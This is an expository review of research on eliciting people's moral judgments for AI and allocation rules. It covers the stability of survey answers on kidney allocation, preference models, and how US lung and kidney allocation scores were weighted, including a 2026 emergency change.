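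Judgments about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ from each other. The people assigned to the airport also judged different excuses, such as a flight leaving in 20 minutes, so this difference doesn't show that airports make people stricter or more lenient. Random assignment made the groups of people comparable, but not the cases they judged. To isolate the effect of the place, the researchers would have to use the same excuse in all three lines.

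They did cleanly vary the order of the questions. Half the participants rated the consequences before judging whether cutting was acceptable, and half afterwards. The order made no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. That is reassuring, but only about 50 people saw each case in each order, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points. The researchers also used a statistical test designed for paired answers, even though different people saw the two orders.

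Awad, Levine and colleagues represent exceptions by starting from a conditional preference network, or CP-net, which stores preferences of the form "red wine rather than white if there is meat". Their example is John, who never lets anyone cut in line at the airport. Elsewhere, he lets people cut if he is on time but not if he is running late. A table with four entries captures this without weights. An additive formula could also capture it. The total would start at zero, with 3 subtracted at the airport and 1 added if John is on time or subtracted if he is late, and John would let the person through if the total was positive. The additive formula would fail if being late made John stricter in one place and more generous in another, but the table would still work.

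The researchers' extended version, called a SEP-net, adds a step between the situation and the judgment. It uses the place and the excuse to predict how people will rate the consequences, then uses those ratings to help predict whether they will approve. This is attractive for a system that has to work in many settings, because the link between consequences and approval might stay the same even when the ranking of excuses changes.

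In Awad, Levine and colleagues' 2025 summary, the better of two versions of the SEP-net predicted 78.7% of individual answers correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, also scored 78.7%, and two other methods scored 76.5% and 71.2%. The SEP-net is a good predictor and is easier to inspect, but its accuracy is not evidence that people reason in those steps. It also learns the likely consequences of each excuse from earlier ratings of that excuse, so somebody would have to supply ratings for a 26th excuse before the model could handle it.

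### A program as the decider

People may object to a machine that ranks patients even if they agree with its ranking. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) first asked 50 people in the United Kingdom what makes a program or a member of staff good at setting treatment priorities. Ratings by another 800 people pointed to four main qualities: agency (the ability to think and plan), emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. People credited human staff with agency and emotion, and thought programs were better at avoiding bias and error.

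Three further studies, with 371, 181 and 378 people, varied how well the program and the staff performed on these qualities. Better performance by the program led people to prefer it to human staff, especially when it did better on bias and error. By contrast, participants in earlier research by Longoni and colleagues preferred a physician's assessment even when they learned that a program performed as well or better. They seem to have feared that a program would ignore what was unique about their case.

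The program's role may also matter. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from upholding a rule that someone else has made, such as a company's ban on forced labor among its suppliers. Across five studies, people rated AI more favorably than humans in the second role. The researchers attribute this to people suspecting humans, but not AI, of ulterior motives.

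A hospital might say that an algorithm decides who gets a lung, or that software applies the points a committee adopted, and both could be true of the same organ allocation system. If the public accepts only the second description, it may have a sound reason, since a committee that sets the points can answer for them. That reason is much weaker if nobody on the committee understands how the software turns patients' records into points.

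These studies asked who should decide, so they don't show whether people want a machine to use different priorities from a surgeon's. Sen's examples of choices that depend on the chooser suggest that people might. Researchers could test this by telling half the respondents that a surgeon will follow their answers and the other half that a program will, and comparing the fitted weights.

### Reasons and artifacts

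A designer has to decide which of these effects to build into a system and which to remove by improving the survey. Most of them can be read either way:

| What changed | Why it may be a reason | Why it may be an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Who has already been served | A group that has received many doses may need the next one less | Displaying each group's share draws attention to it |
| Urgency in a line | Waiting does more harm to some people | A vivid excuse may seem more urgent than it is |
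| An equal survival prediction | It replaces guesses about who will benefit | A percentage may crowd out facts that are harder to compare |
| An "AI" label on a prediction | AI forecasts may be more accurate | The prediction itself is the same |
| An option to treat people equally | It lets people express a view that a forced choice hides | It lets people avoid an unpleasant choice |

Past allocations and urgency are the most defensible reasons for changing an answer, because they affect what happens to someone who has to wait. The "AI" or "doctor" label is the most doubtful reason, unless respondents know something about how accurate each is. The main disputes are over whether predictions and equal treatment should count.

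Further experiments could settle part of these disputes. If people only need to know that both patients will do equally well, saying so in words should have the same effect as showing two identical percentages. If only the percentages change their answers, the format is probably responsible. Researchers could also ask people who choose equal treatment whether they want the car to ignore age or would rather not say.

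But measuring an effect doesn't show whether a good reason or a distraction caused it, because either can change the same number of people's answers by the same amount. In the example of the two drinkers, most people choose the lighter drinker if they must choose and flip a coin if they can. One designer could conclude that the forced choice created a preference, and another that the coin option hid a weak but genuine one. Deciding between these conclusions requires judging whether one drink a week should affect a patient's claim to a kidney at all.

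## Repeated surveys and interviews with the same people

To learn whether a person would give the same answer next week, researchers have to ask that person the same question again. A randomised experiment can't show this because it compares groups. If the answer changes while the patients and the wording stay the same, the cause may be a change in the person's values, a passing influence such as tiredness, or chance.

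### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed 10–18% of their answers when asked again about controversial pairs of kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second, and invited them to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They reordered the attributes and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognize.

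Their measure, response stability, is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who picks Ada in eight sessions and Ben in two has a response stability of 80%. The second study produced these averages:

| Pair | Answers favoring the more popular patient | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
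| Controversial, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. On the controversial ones, about one answer in seven or eight differed from the person's usual choice. The researchers give a range of 10–18%, but across the two studies, the averages for pairs that really divided people were between 10% and 14%. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four had a stability below 60%. Only 5 of the 52 people analyzed gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

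Even on the second controversial pair, most respondents usually picked the same patient, so the group's near-even split came mainly from disagreement between people.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was close. The researchers estimated each person's weights, used them to score both patients, and found that answers to the controversial pairs were more stable when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, respondents had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. For the second controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all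 five attributes and was still 99% stable.

Theories of choice predict that people will answer more slowly and less consistently when they value two options almost equally. In one standard model, people accumulate evidence until one option passes a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this model to justify treating speed as a sign of strong preference. *Time will tell* (2018) links reversals to weak preferences. If people's valuations vary a little from moment to moment, the variation is more likely to flip a choice when the two options are close in value.

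Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are also the most informative questions. Adaptive questioning looks for close calls, so it collects the answers that people are most likely to reverse.

### A larger survey and its dropouts

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart, each with 60 pairs of patients described by eight attributes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when seven attributes favored one patient and one favored the other.

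Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The researchers analyzed the 404, or 29% of those who started. Boerstler and colleagues kept a larger share, 19 of 30 people in their first study and 52 of 82 in their second.

People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the results may understate how often the public changes its answers. Suppose the 404 who returned changed 13% of their answers and everyone else would have changed 25%. The average for all 1,410 would then be almost 22%. The results could also overstate how often answers change, if some people settled on a firm rule in the first session and left because they found the rest boring. Data from those who stayed can't show which is true, and a one-off public survey would include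 both people who would return and people who wouldn't.

### Model stability

Six repeated pairs can't cover everything a person cares about, so both teams fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers and checked how often the models made the same predictions about other pairs. This agreement, called model stability, can differ from response stability. Someone who is torn over the repeated pairs may keep reversing those answers while their weights stay fixed. Someone else may gradually care less about patients' drinking but still answer all six pairs the same way, if none of the six depends on it.

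In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. The researchers also simulated a respondent who always applied one fixed order of priorities, starting with the longest wait. Models of this respondent's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. More than half of the disagreement would therefore appear even in someone whose priorities never changed. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide. But real people with fixed weights may often choose randomly in close calls, which the simulated respondent never does, and this could explain some or all of the remaining disagreement.

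Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about 6 points less than models of the same person's separate sessions. The researchers find this small gap surprising, but the models learned from unequal amounts of data. Each model of a person learned from all of that person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while each model of a single session learned from 60. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be larger.

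Keswani and colleagues correct their measure of model stability for agreement by chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This decline is better evidence of real change than a low average would be, since random variation should be as large over two days as over eight.

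They then divided the 404 people at the median of each measure:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers | 55 | 153 |

The people with stable answers moved toward simpler rules, relying more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. The researchers measure this with entropy, which is 0 if one attribute has all the weight and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. These respondents may have worked out what they cared about or may have been tired, and their choices would look the same in both cases.

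The people with unstable answers continued to use many attributes. For the 55 whose models were stable, the reversals look like random variation around fixed priorities. The 153 are harder to interpret. Their estimated weights changed a lot, but the measure sums squared changes from one session to the next, so noise in the estimates also increases it. They also answered faster than the 55, even though close decisions should slow people down, which suggests that some of them weren't thinking very hard.

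Unstable people were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 unstable people than for the other 147, and a language model trained on everyone's answers was wrong 5 points more often. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who picks Ada 85% of the time will mispredict about 15% of their answers. The better sign of change is that the networks' errors for the 153 increased with time after training, for three of the four sessions the researchers trained on. Constant random variation wouldn't cause this increase, but growing carelessness could.

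### What a changed answer proves

Suppose a respondent's weights never change and, under the Bradley–Terry model, give them an 85% chance of picking Ada over Ben each time. Over ten repeats they will usually pick Ben once or twice, and their response stability will average 85%. The controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study averaged 86–88%, so people whose values never changed could have produced those figures.

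Someone who flips a coin every time has an expected stability of about 62% over ten repeats, rather than 50%. Only 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences (25%) split five–five. In the rest, chance puts one patient ahead, and that patient counts as the person's usual choice. Expected stability is 59% with 20 repeats and 66% with six. In Keswani and colleagues' survey, people who completed three sessions saw each pair six times and people who completed five saw it ten times, so a coin-flipper who left early would look more stable than one who stayed.

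Surveys that ask only twice measure how often answers change between the two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate, in each of six dilemmas, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. This figure is not directly comparable with the 14% for the first controversial kidney pair, because someone who picks Ada 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The kidney answers were therefore probably less steady than the dilemma ratings, although the dilemmas also let people choose a neutral midpoint.

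Near-indifference doesn't easily explain all of the reversals in the dilemmas. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average reversal was 3.6 points, roughly a move from 2 to 5 or 6. Someone with almost no preference would more naturally move from 3 to 5. At least some people seem to have held fairly strong but opposite views on the two days.

Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. A person who picks Ada five times and then Ben five times scores 50%, and so does a person who alternates between them, but only the first seems to have changed their mind. Pairs that appear twice in one session offer another check. Answers given a few minutes apart can easily differ through random variation, but a person's values are unlikely to change in that time. If answers from different days disagree more often than answers from the same day, the difference between the two rates is a fairer estimate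 of how much people changed.

High stability doesn't prove conviction either. In McElfresh and colleagues' example of the two drinkers, someone who picked the lighter drinker ten times would score 100%, even if they would rather have flipped a coin. Conversely, Boerstler and colleagues note that a person may be consistently indifferent between two patients and pick a different one each day. They add that the patients do care which of them is picked.

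### Twenty interviews

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, because choices alone don't reveal reasons. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and talked through their reasons. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, in which many people had reversed their answers.

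Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four gave weight to waiting time only when it reached about five years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and these four based their threshold on that figure. A different figure would probably have led them to a different threshold, even if their values were the same.

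Participants also used other shortcuts. Some ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in waiting time. Some compared the patients on the attribute they considered most important and looked at the next only if the patients were close on the first. Others counted points. One participant gave one patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other patient two, for work hours and waiting time. With such shortcuts, the weight of an attribute can depend on how the patients compare on the other attributes. One participant said that waiting time counted for more in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways.

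Four people changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but later treated it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, some because they wanted more information about the patients. If a survey respondent guesses at such missing information differently on two days, their answers may differ even though their values haven't changed.

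Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea that a computer could do the "cold math" and spare people guilt, while another feared losing the sense that a person's life has value. With so few participants, these results show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving attributes weights and adding them up came closest to their own. But they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much. In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions to rate the importance of each attribute. The ratings matched people's choices least well among those with the most stable answers, probably because they named more attributes than they used.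 A designer who simply asks people for weights may therefore end up with more attributes than they use.

### How a linear model misreads a threshold

Suppose a respondent values having any dependents as much as 10 extra years of life, and doesn't care how many there are. A linear model has to give every dependent the same weight. If patients with zero, one, two and three dependents are equally common, the straight line that best fits this person's values makes each dependent worth 3 years:

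| Dependents | Worth to the respondent | Worth in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 0 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 3 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 9 years |

When a patient with one child competes against a childless patient who would gain 5 more years of life, the respondent chooses the parent, by 10 points to 5, but the model scores the childless patient higher, by 5 to 3. When a patient with three children competes against a patient with one child who would gain 4 more years, the respondent treats the two as equal on children and chooses the one who would gain more years. The model scores the patient with three children higher, by 6 to 4. It gives too little weight to the first child and too much to additional children.

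A model can make such mistakes and still predict most answers, because in many pairs a large difference in another attribute determines the answer. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, reanalyzed Boerstler and colleagues' data with a model that learns a separate curve for each attribute and lets one attribute alter the curves of the others. Their model predicted 90% of answers correctly in both studies, while a linear model predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second.

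The two models can nevertheless describe the same person differently. For one respondent, the new model was right 78% of the time and the linear model 76%. According to the new model, this person mainly cared whether a patient had any dependents, and considered years of life only if there were none. A linear model can't express that condition, which is the kind of interaction Kagan warns about. The difference in accuracy is so small that the data hardly favor one description over the other. The new model did recover the thresholds of a simulated respondent whose rule the researchers had written. For a real person, the obvious check is to show them the rule and ask whether they recognize it.

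Misreading a rule can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose the respondent in the example followed the same rule in two sessions. A linear model would give dependents a large weight in a session with many childless patients, where the respondent would often choose on that basis, and almost no weight in a session where nearly everyone had children.

### Which answer should count

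One reason to prefer the first answer is that the survey hasn't yet influenced it. By the third session, respondents have already judged 120 pairs, and some may be using a shortcut they would never apply to a real patient. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if fatigue explains the simpler rules, a designer might do better to rely on answers people gave while considering all the information. But many respondents will never have thought about kidney allocation before the first question.

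A respondent's last answer benefits from the experience of giving the earlier ones. People often discover what they value by making choices, and they may arrive at a simpler rule. Later decisions also normally replace earlier ones. Someone who revises a will expects the new version to apply, and a robot's user would be annoyed if it went back to an old ethical profile. But a person revising a will knows they are doing it, whereas a survey respondent who picks Ben on Thursday may not remember picking Ada on Monday, in which case they can hardly have meant to overrule that choice.

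Philosophers tend to favor the most considered answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe reflective equilibrium, the most common method in ethics, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. The method can't work while someone holds opposite judgments about the same case. They don't object to people changing their minds for a reason, but if there was no reason, and no independent way to tell which answer is correct, they doubt that either can be trusted. By this standard, the participant who came to see work as a sign of quality of life has given the designer a good reason to use the later answer.

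It is hard to tell which of a person's answers is the most considered. Time spent is a poor guide, since slower answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study more often departed from people's usual choice. Organized discussion is a better way to get considered answers, but it is expensive. *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated two days of meetings about who should get critical care in an extreme pandemic. Forty-seven members of the public in Quebec and Ontario heard from doctors and ethicists on the first day and deliberated a week later. About four in five reported a change of perspective on at least some of the criteria and values, so a quick survey might have missed much of what these people thought once they were informed. However, participants judged their own changes afterward, and organizers can influence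 the outcome of a discussion through their choice of speakers.

A public formula may not require settling which of one person's answers counts. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a survey on the value of health gains, argues that decision makers need reproducible overall findings more than they need consistent individuals. The controversial pair that split 52.9% to 47.1% supports this. With 52 respondents, the choice of participants contributes a standard error of about five percentage points, and people's reversals add only about one, so asking more people would reduce the error more than asking the same people again. The argument fails if the changes all go in one direction, for example if everyone drops the less important attributes as the sessions go on.

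A personal profile uses only one person's answers, so changes in them can't average out across respondents, but the software could show the user the two conflicting answers and ask why they differ. If the user has changed their mind, the new answer should replace the old one. If they see the two people being compared as equal, the software can draw lots. If they were guessing at a missing fact, it can try to supply it.

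## Public weighting exercises behind organ allocation in the United States

A public formula for allocating organs needs one set of weights, chosen in advance. In the United States, surveys supplied part of the evidence for those weights. In 2020, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national allocation rules under federal oversight, asked patients, transplant staff and others how to weigh competing claims to donor lungs. It repeated the exercise for kidneys in 2022. Since March 2023, a formula that draws on the 2020 exercise has ranked candidates for lungs.

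### From classes to a composite score

The older rules sorted candidates into classes by whether they were inside a circle around the donor hospital and whether their blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible. Lung candidates had also had a numerical score since 2005, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Two thirds of the score reflected how urgently they needed a transplant, and one third reflected how long they could expect to survive in the first year after one. But a high score could not move a candidate into a higher class. If a circle ended at 250 nautical miles, a very sick candidate at 251 could rank below a much healthier one at 249.

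OPTN calls the replacement continuous distribution, and adopted it for lungs with the stated aim of removing rigid boundaries and considering each candidate as a whole. Each candidate now gets a composite allocation score for each donor organ, calculated with an additive formula of the kind decision analysts use. A curve converts each of the candidate's attributes into a rating from 0 to 1, and the attribute's weight is the most points it can add to the score. Distance still counts, but two extra miles lower the score by only a fraction of a point, which a sicker candidate can easily make up.

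The network's committees built the rating scales from clinical data, but they asked people about the weights because they regarded those as value judgments.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Both surveys used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method that Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Participants see two attributes at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone rates urgency over survival at 3, urgency over proximity at 5 and survival over proximity at 3. The analyst enters these answers in a table, with the reciprocals in the opposite cells:

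| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Proximity | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean of the first row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. Dividing each row's mean by the total of the three means, 3.87, gives the weights. Saaty's own procedure uses matrix algebra but gives the same result with three attributes.

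These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival three times as much as proximity, then urgency should matter nine times as much as proximity, but the participant said five. The method produces a compromise of about six. This participant would pass the method's standard test for whether answers are too inconsistent to use.

A more serious problem is that the scale turns words into ratios. In the lung survey, a 3 was labeled "moderate", and the calculation counts it as three times as important, though someone who chose the word may not have meant anything that exact. If "moderate" meant twice as important, and the stronger preference for urgency over proximity meant three times, the same opinions would give weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The robot's users had the same difficulty with their grades from 1 to 5.

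The answers also depend on the range that participants have in mind. They cannot say how much proximity matters without knowing whether the choice is between 10 miles and 50 or between 10 and 4,000. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, gives an example. The network had hired a research firm, RTI International, to estimate the weights implicit in its existing lung policy from records of past rankings. Proximity had a weight of 81% when the comparison was between a candidate at the donor hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles away. With less extreme distances, its weight was far smaller, though still the largest.

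### The kidney exercise

For kidneys, the network tried to fix the range by describing each attribute as a type of patient, such as "an extremely (biologically) difficult to match candidate". Four days after the survey opened, it had to clarify that participants comparing "a very nearby candidate" with someone else should assume the other person was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight.

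*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes an exercise in which 431 people compared eight attributes, which make 28 pairs, between January and March 2022. Of the participants, 65% were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients (mostly transplant recipients and their relatives) and about 1% belonged to the general public or described themselves as "other". Larkin reminds the kidney committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

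Pooling the answers would mostly have reproduced the views of hospital staff, so the network also calculated a version in which six groups count equally. This version has the opposite imbalance, because the roughly four members of the general public have as much combined influence as some 280 hospital professionals, or about 70 each. Neither method comes close to representing the views of Americans as a whole.

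Medical urgency ranked first in this survey. The urgent patient had run out of places on the body where doctors can connect a dialysis machine and would die without a transplant. On average, participants preferred this patient to each of the other seven, including a child, a past living donor and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. Placement efficiency, meaning a short trip for the organ, came last.

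Participants were asked to judge each comparison with everything else equal, and several wrote that they couldn't. One thought that an urgent patient's priority depends on other factors, including predicted longevity, which makes it hard to rank urgent patients "in general". Another chose the urgent patient over the hard-to-match one, but asked what would happen if this were the hard-to-match patient's only chance of a transplant. Two objected to comparing children with patients who would keep a kidney for a long time, because children usually would too.

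The first participant's view violates preferential independence, so no fixed weight for urgency can represent it. The second participant doesn't know the chance of another kidney, which the survey could have included. The objection about children is that a child will usually earn points for both longevity and age, so a participant who values childhood partly for the years ahead counts those years twice.

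One participant's proposal would not have fit the additive formula. It would have given a patient with blood type B, who has trouble finding a donor, credit for 1 year of waiting in the first year, 1.3 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The value of a year's wait would then have depended on the patient's blood type and on how long they had already waited.

Larkin prints these comments without counting how many people shared each view, so they don't show how common the views were. In several of them, people ask for an exception process for patients who have lost access to dialysis, similar to the ones for livers and lungs. The formula would still rank patients by default, but a doctor would argue for an exception for an individual patient.

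### The lung exercise and the score that followed

The 2020 lung survey was smaller but had a better balance of participants. Of 196 people, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, which Alcorn attributes to a deliberate effort to reach them. Participants compared six attributes and took eight minutes on average. Priority for candidates under 18 ranked first and placement efficiency ranked last.

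The groups disagreed about much of the rest. Hospital professionals were the only group to put urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, put past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When comparing urgency with survival, both patients and hospital professionals disagreed among themselves, with some giving extreme answers in each direction even though the average was near the middle.

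The committee compared these results with its own answers to the same questions, the policy then in force and the requirements of federal law. It then chose weights to simulate. The final weights differ a good deal from both sets of answers. The last column shows a later change:

| Attribute | Survey, groups counted equally | Lung committee, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
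| Urgency | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard to match biologically | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

(The committee's figure for biology appears as 10% in Alcorn's table, but the column would then add up to only 91%. The committee's overall split of 54% for equity and 46% for utility also implies 19%.)

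Between the survey and the adopted score, the weight on survival rose the most, and the weight on past living donation fell by more than half. The network counts urgency as utility, and under that grouping the weight on equity fell from 54% in the committee's answers to 40% in the adopted score. The grouping is debatable. Persad and colleagues would put urgency with the principles that favor the worst off, which would raise the equity share of the adopted score to 65%.

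The weight given to survival may have changed partly because the survey and the adopted score define survival differently. Survey participants weighed survival for at least one year after a transplant, while the score uses expected survival over five years. Some participants wrote that one year was too short, and one said their vote would be different for longer-term outcomes. The survey did not collect votes on those outcomes, so it provides no weight for five-year survival.

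It also contains nothing about the curves, which can matter as much as the weights. As OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out, the original score gave a candidate

25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

points for urgency, where *d* is the number of days the candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. Someone who can expect to live the whole year gets 0 points. Nine months earns about 1.3, six months 4.2, three months 10.6, and a candidate who would die at once gets all 25. Survival after a transplant follows a straight line, at 5 points for each expected year out of the first five. Falling from twelve expected months to nine is therefore worth about three months of survival after a transplant, and falling from six to three is worth about fifteen. Participants who gave urgency a weight never said whether they wanted it to rise so steeply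 for the sickest.

### What happened under the score

Early results were good. The 2024 OPTN/SRTR annual report, produced by the network and the national transplant registry, shows that the transplant rate passed 350 per 100 patient-years of waiting for the first time. Deaths before transplant fell among the sickest candidates, even though they made up a growing share of the list. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) also finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival. It reports better access for short candidates, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors.

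These figures compare one period with another, and other things also changed, such as the technology for keeping lungs usable on long trips. The score may be responsible for much of the improvement, but the figures can't show how much.

The change also had drawbacks. The share of lung transplants involving a distance of 500 miles or more rose from less than 15% to more than half. Candidates with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, remained at a disadvantage. The network adjusted the score for blood type in September 2023, six months after it came into use, and in 2025 the network's lung committee was proposing a further adjustment.

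### Weights chosen before anyone saw the results

Participants chose among attributes without seeing how their choices would affect patients, so Zilberstein and colleagues' objection to questions about means rather than ends applies fully here. A few participants tried to work out the consequences. One argued that if people must be very ill to get a lung, they will need harder and more expensive treatment beforehand and do worse after surgery. This is a prediction about the whole system, but participants could express it in the survey only through a number from 1 to 9.

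Both exercises were meant to help a committee decide which sets of weights to simulate, and the committee saw the simulation results before it proposed a policy. Valapour and colleagues ran such a simulation for lungs. They took everyone on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019, applied six possible versions of the composite score, and compared each with the old system of geographic circles over ten runs. Simulated deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47%, depending on the version.

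The committee knew the likely outcomes of each version of the allocation policy when it chose, but the people who took the survey did not. If one version prevents more deaths on the waiting list and another gives recipients longer lives, the committee can't learn from the survey which one participants would have picked. Researchers working on heart allocation have started to ask people about such outcomes directly.

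The simulation study measured transplants, deaths, distances and how many organs would have to be flown, but not whether the people who place organs would follow the list.

### The emergency change of 2026

Organs sometimes go to someone other than the next candidate in the ranking, a practice called allocation out of sequence. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, documented a rise in this practice that coincided with the new lung score. The network's Board told the lung committee to look for changes that would make placing lungs simpler. On November 20, 2025, the Board approved one of these changes as an emergency action, without the usual public comment beforehand, and it took effect on May 7, 2026.

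The change raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% of the score and cut every other weight in proportion. OPTN reasoned that lungs would travel shorter distances, fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list, placing a lung would be simpler, and staff would have less reason to depart from the ranking.

This argument has some merit, because a ranking that people bypass doesn't carry out anyone's priorities, however carefully a committee elicited them. But according to the summary of the November meeting by OPTN (2025), HRSA's own data already showed a significant national decline in out-of-sequence allocation, especially for lungs, to near the level before the new score. The short deadline had also constrained the modeling, according to the same summary. The network expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but not end it.

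The Board also replaced the distance curve, so the change was larger than the increase in weight from 10% to 15% suggests. Suppose two hypothetical candidates, Grace and Hugo, are at hospitals 200 and 1,000 nautical miles from the donor. They are otherwise alike, except that Hugo can expect one more year of life in the five years after a transplant, which the original score valued at 5 points.

| | Grace (200 miles) | Hugo (1,000 miles) |
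|---|---|---|
| Original score: everything except distance | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Original score: distance | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| **Original total** | **33.7** | **37.2** |
| New score: everything except distance | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| New score: distance | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| **New total** | **36.6** | **32.1** |

Hugo would have received the offer before May 2026, but Grace receives it now. The change in weight alone would not have caused this, since Hugo would still lead by about 2.4 points if the Board had moved the weight to 15% and kept the old curves. The new curve takes away less than half a point between 100 and 400 miles, but another 9 points between 400 and 1,000. Hugo needed about four months more expected survival than Grace to overcome the distance under the original score, and now needs almost two years more.

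The main evidence on real candidates is a study in *CHEST* by Maryam Valapour and colleagues, who used national registry data on 3,917 adults at 61 transplant centers. According to Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026), 23.9% of candidates who ranked in the top ten for a lung under the earlier policy fell out of the top ten under the new one. Candidates who are hard to match, including those with blood type O, fell in the rankings more than others.

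The researchers also estimated how many compatible donors each center's patients can effectively draw on, after discounting distant donors as the score does. Centers in the West already had about 30% fewer than centers in the Midwest, and the change widened the regional gaps. The estimate fell in every region because a steeper discount for distance lowers everyone's count, even though the number of donated lungs stays the same. Relative gains and losses therefore matter more than the overall drop. The study models rankings, so it can't yet show whether more people will die waiting.

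Opposition has been broad. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) says that the lung committee opposed the change unanimously. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, fourteen directors of lung transplant programs in California and Washington State also report the committee's opposition. They call the amendment a "blunt instrument" with proven harms and unproven benefits, and ask the network to revoke it. The Lung Transplant Foundation also quotes a response from the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation that criticized the evidence and the use of the emergency route.

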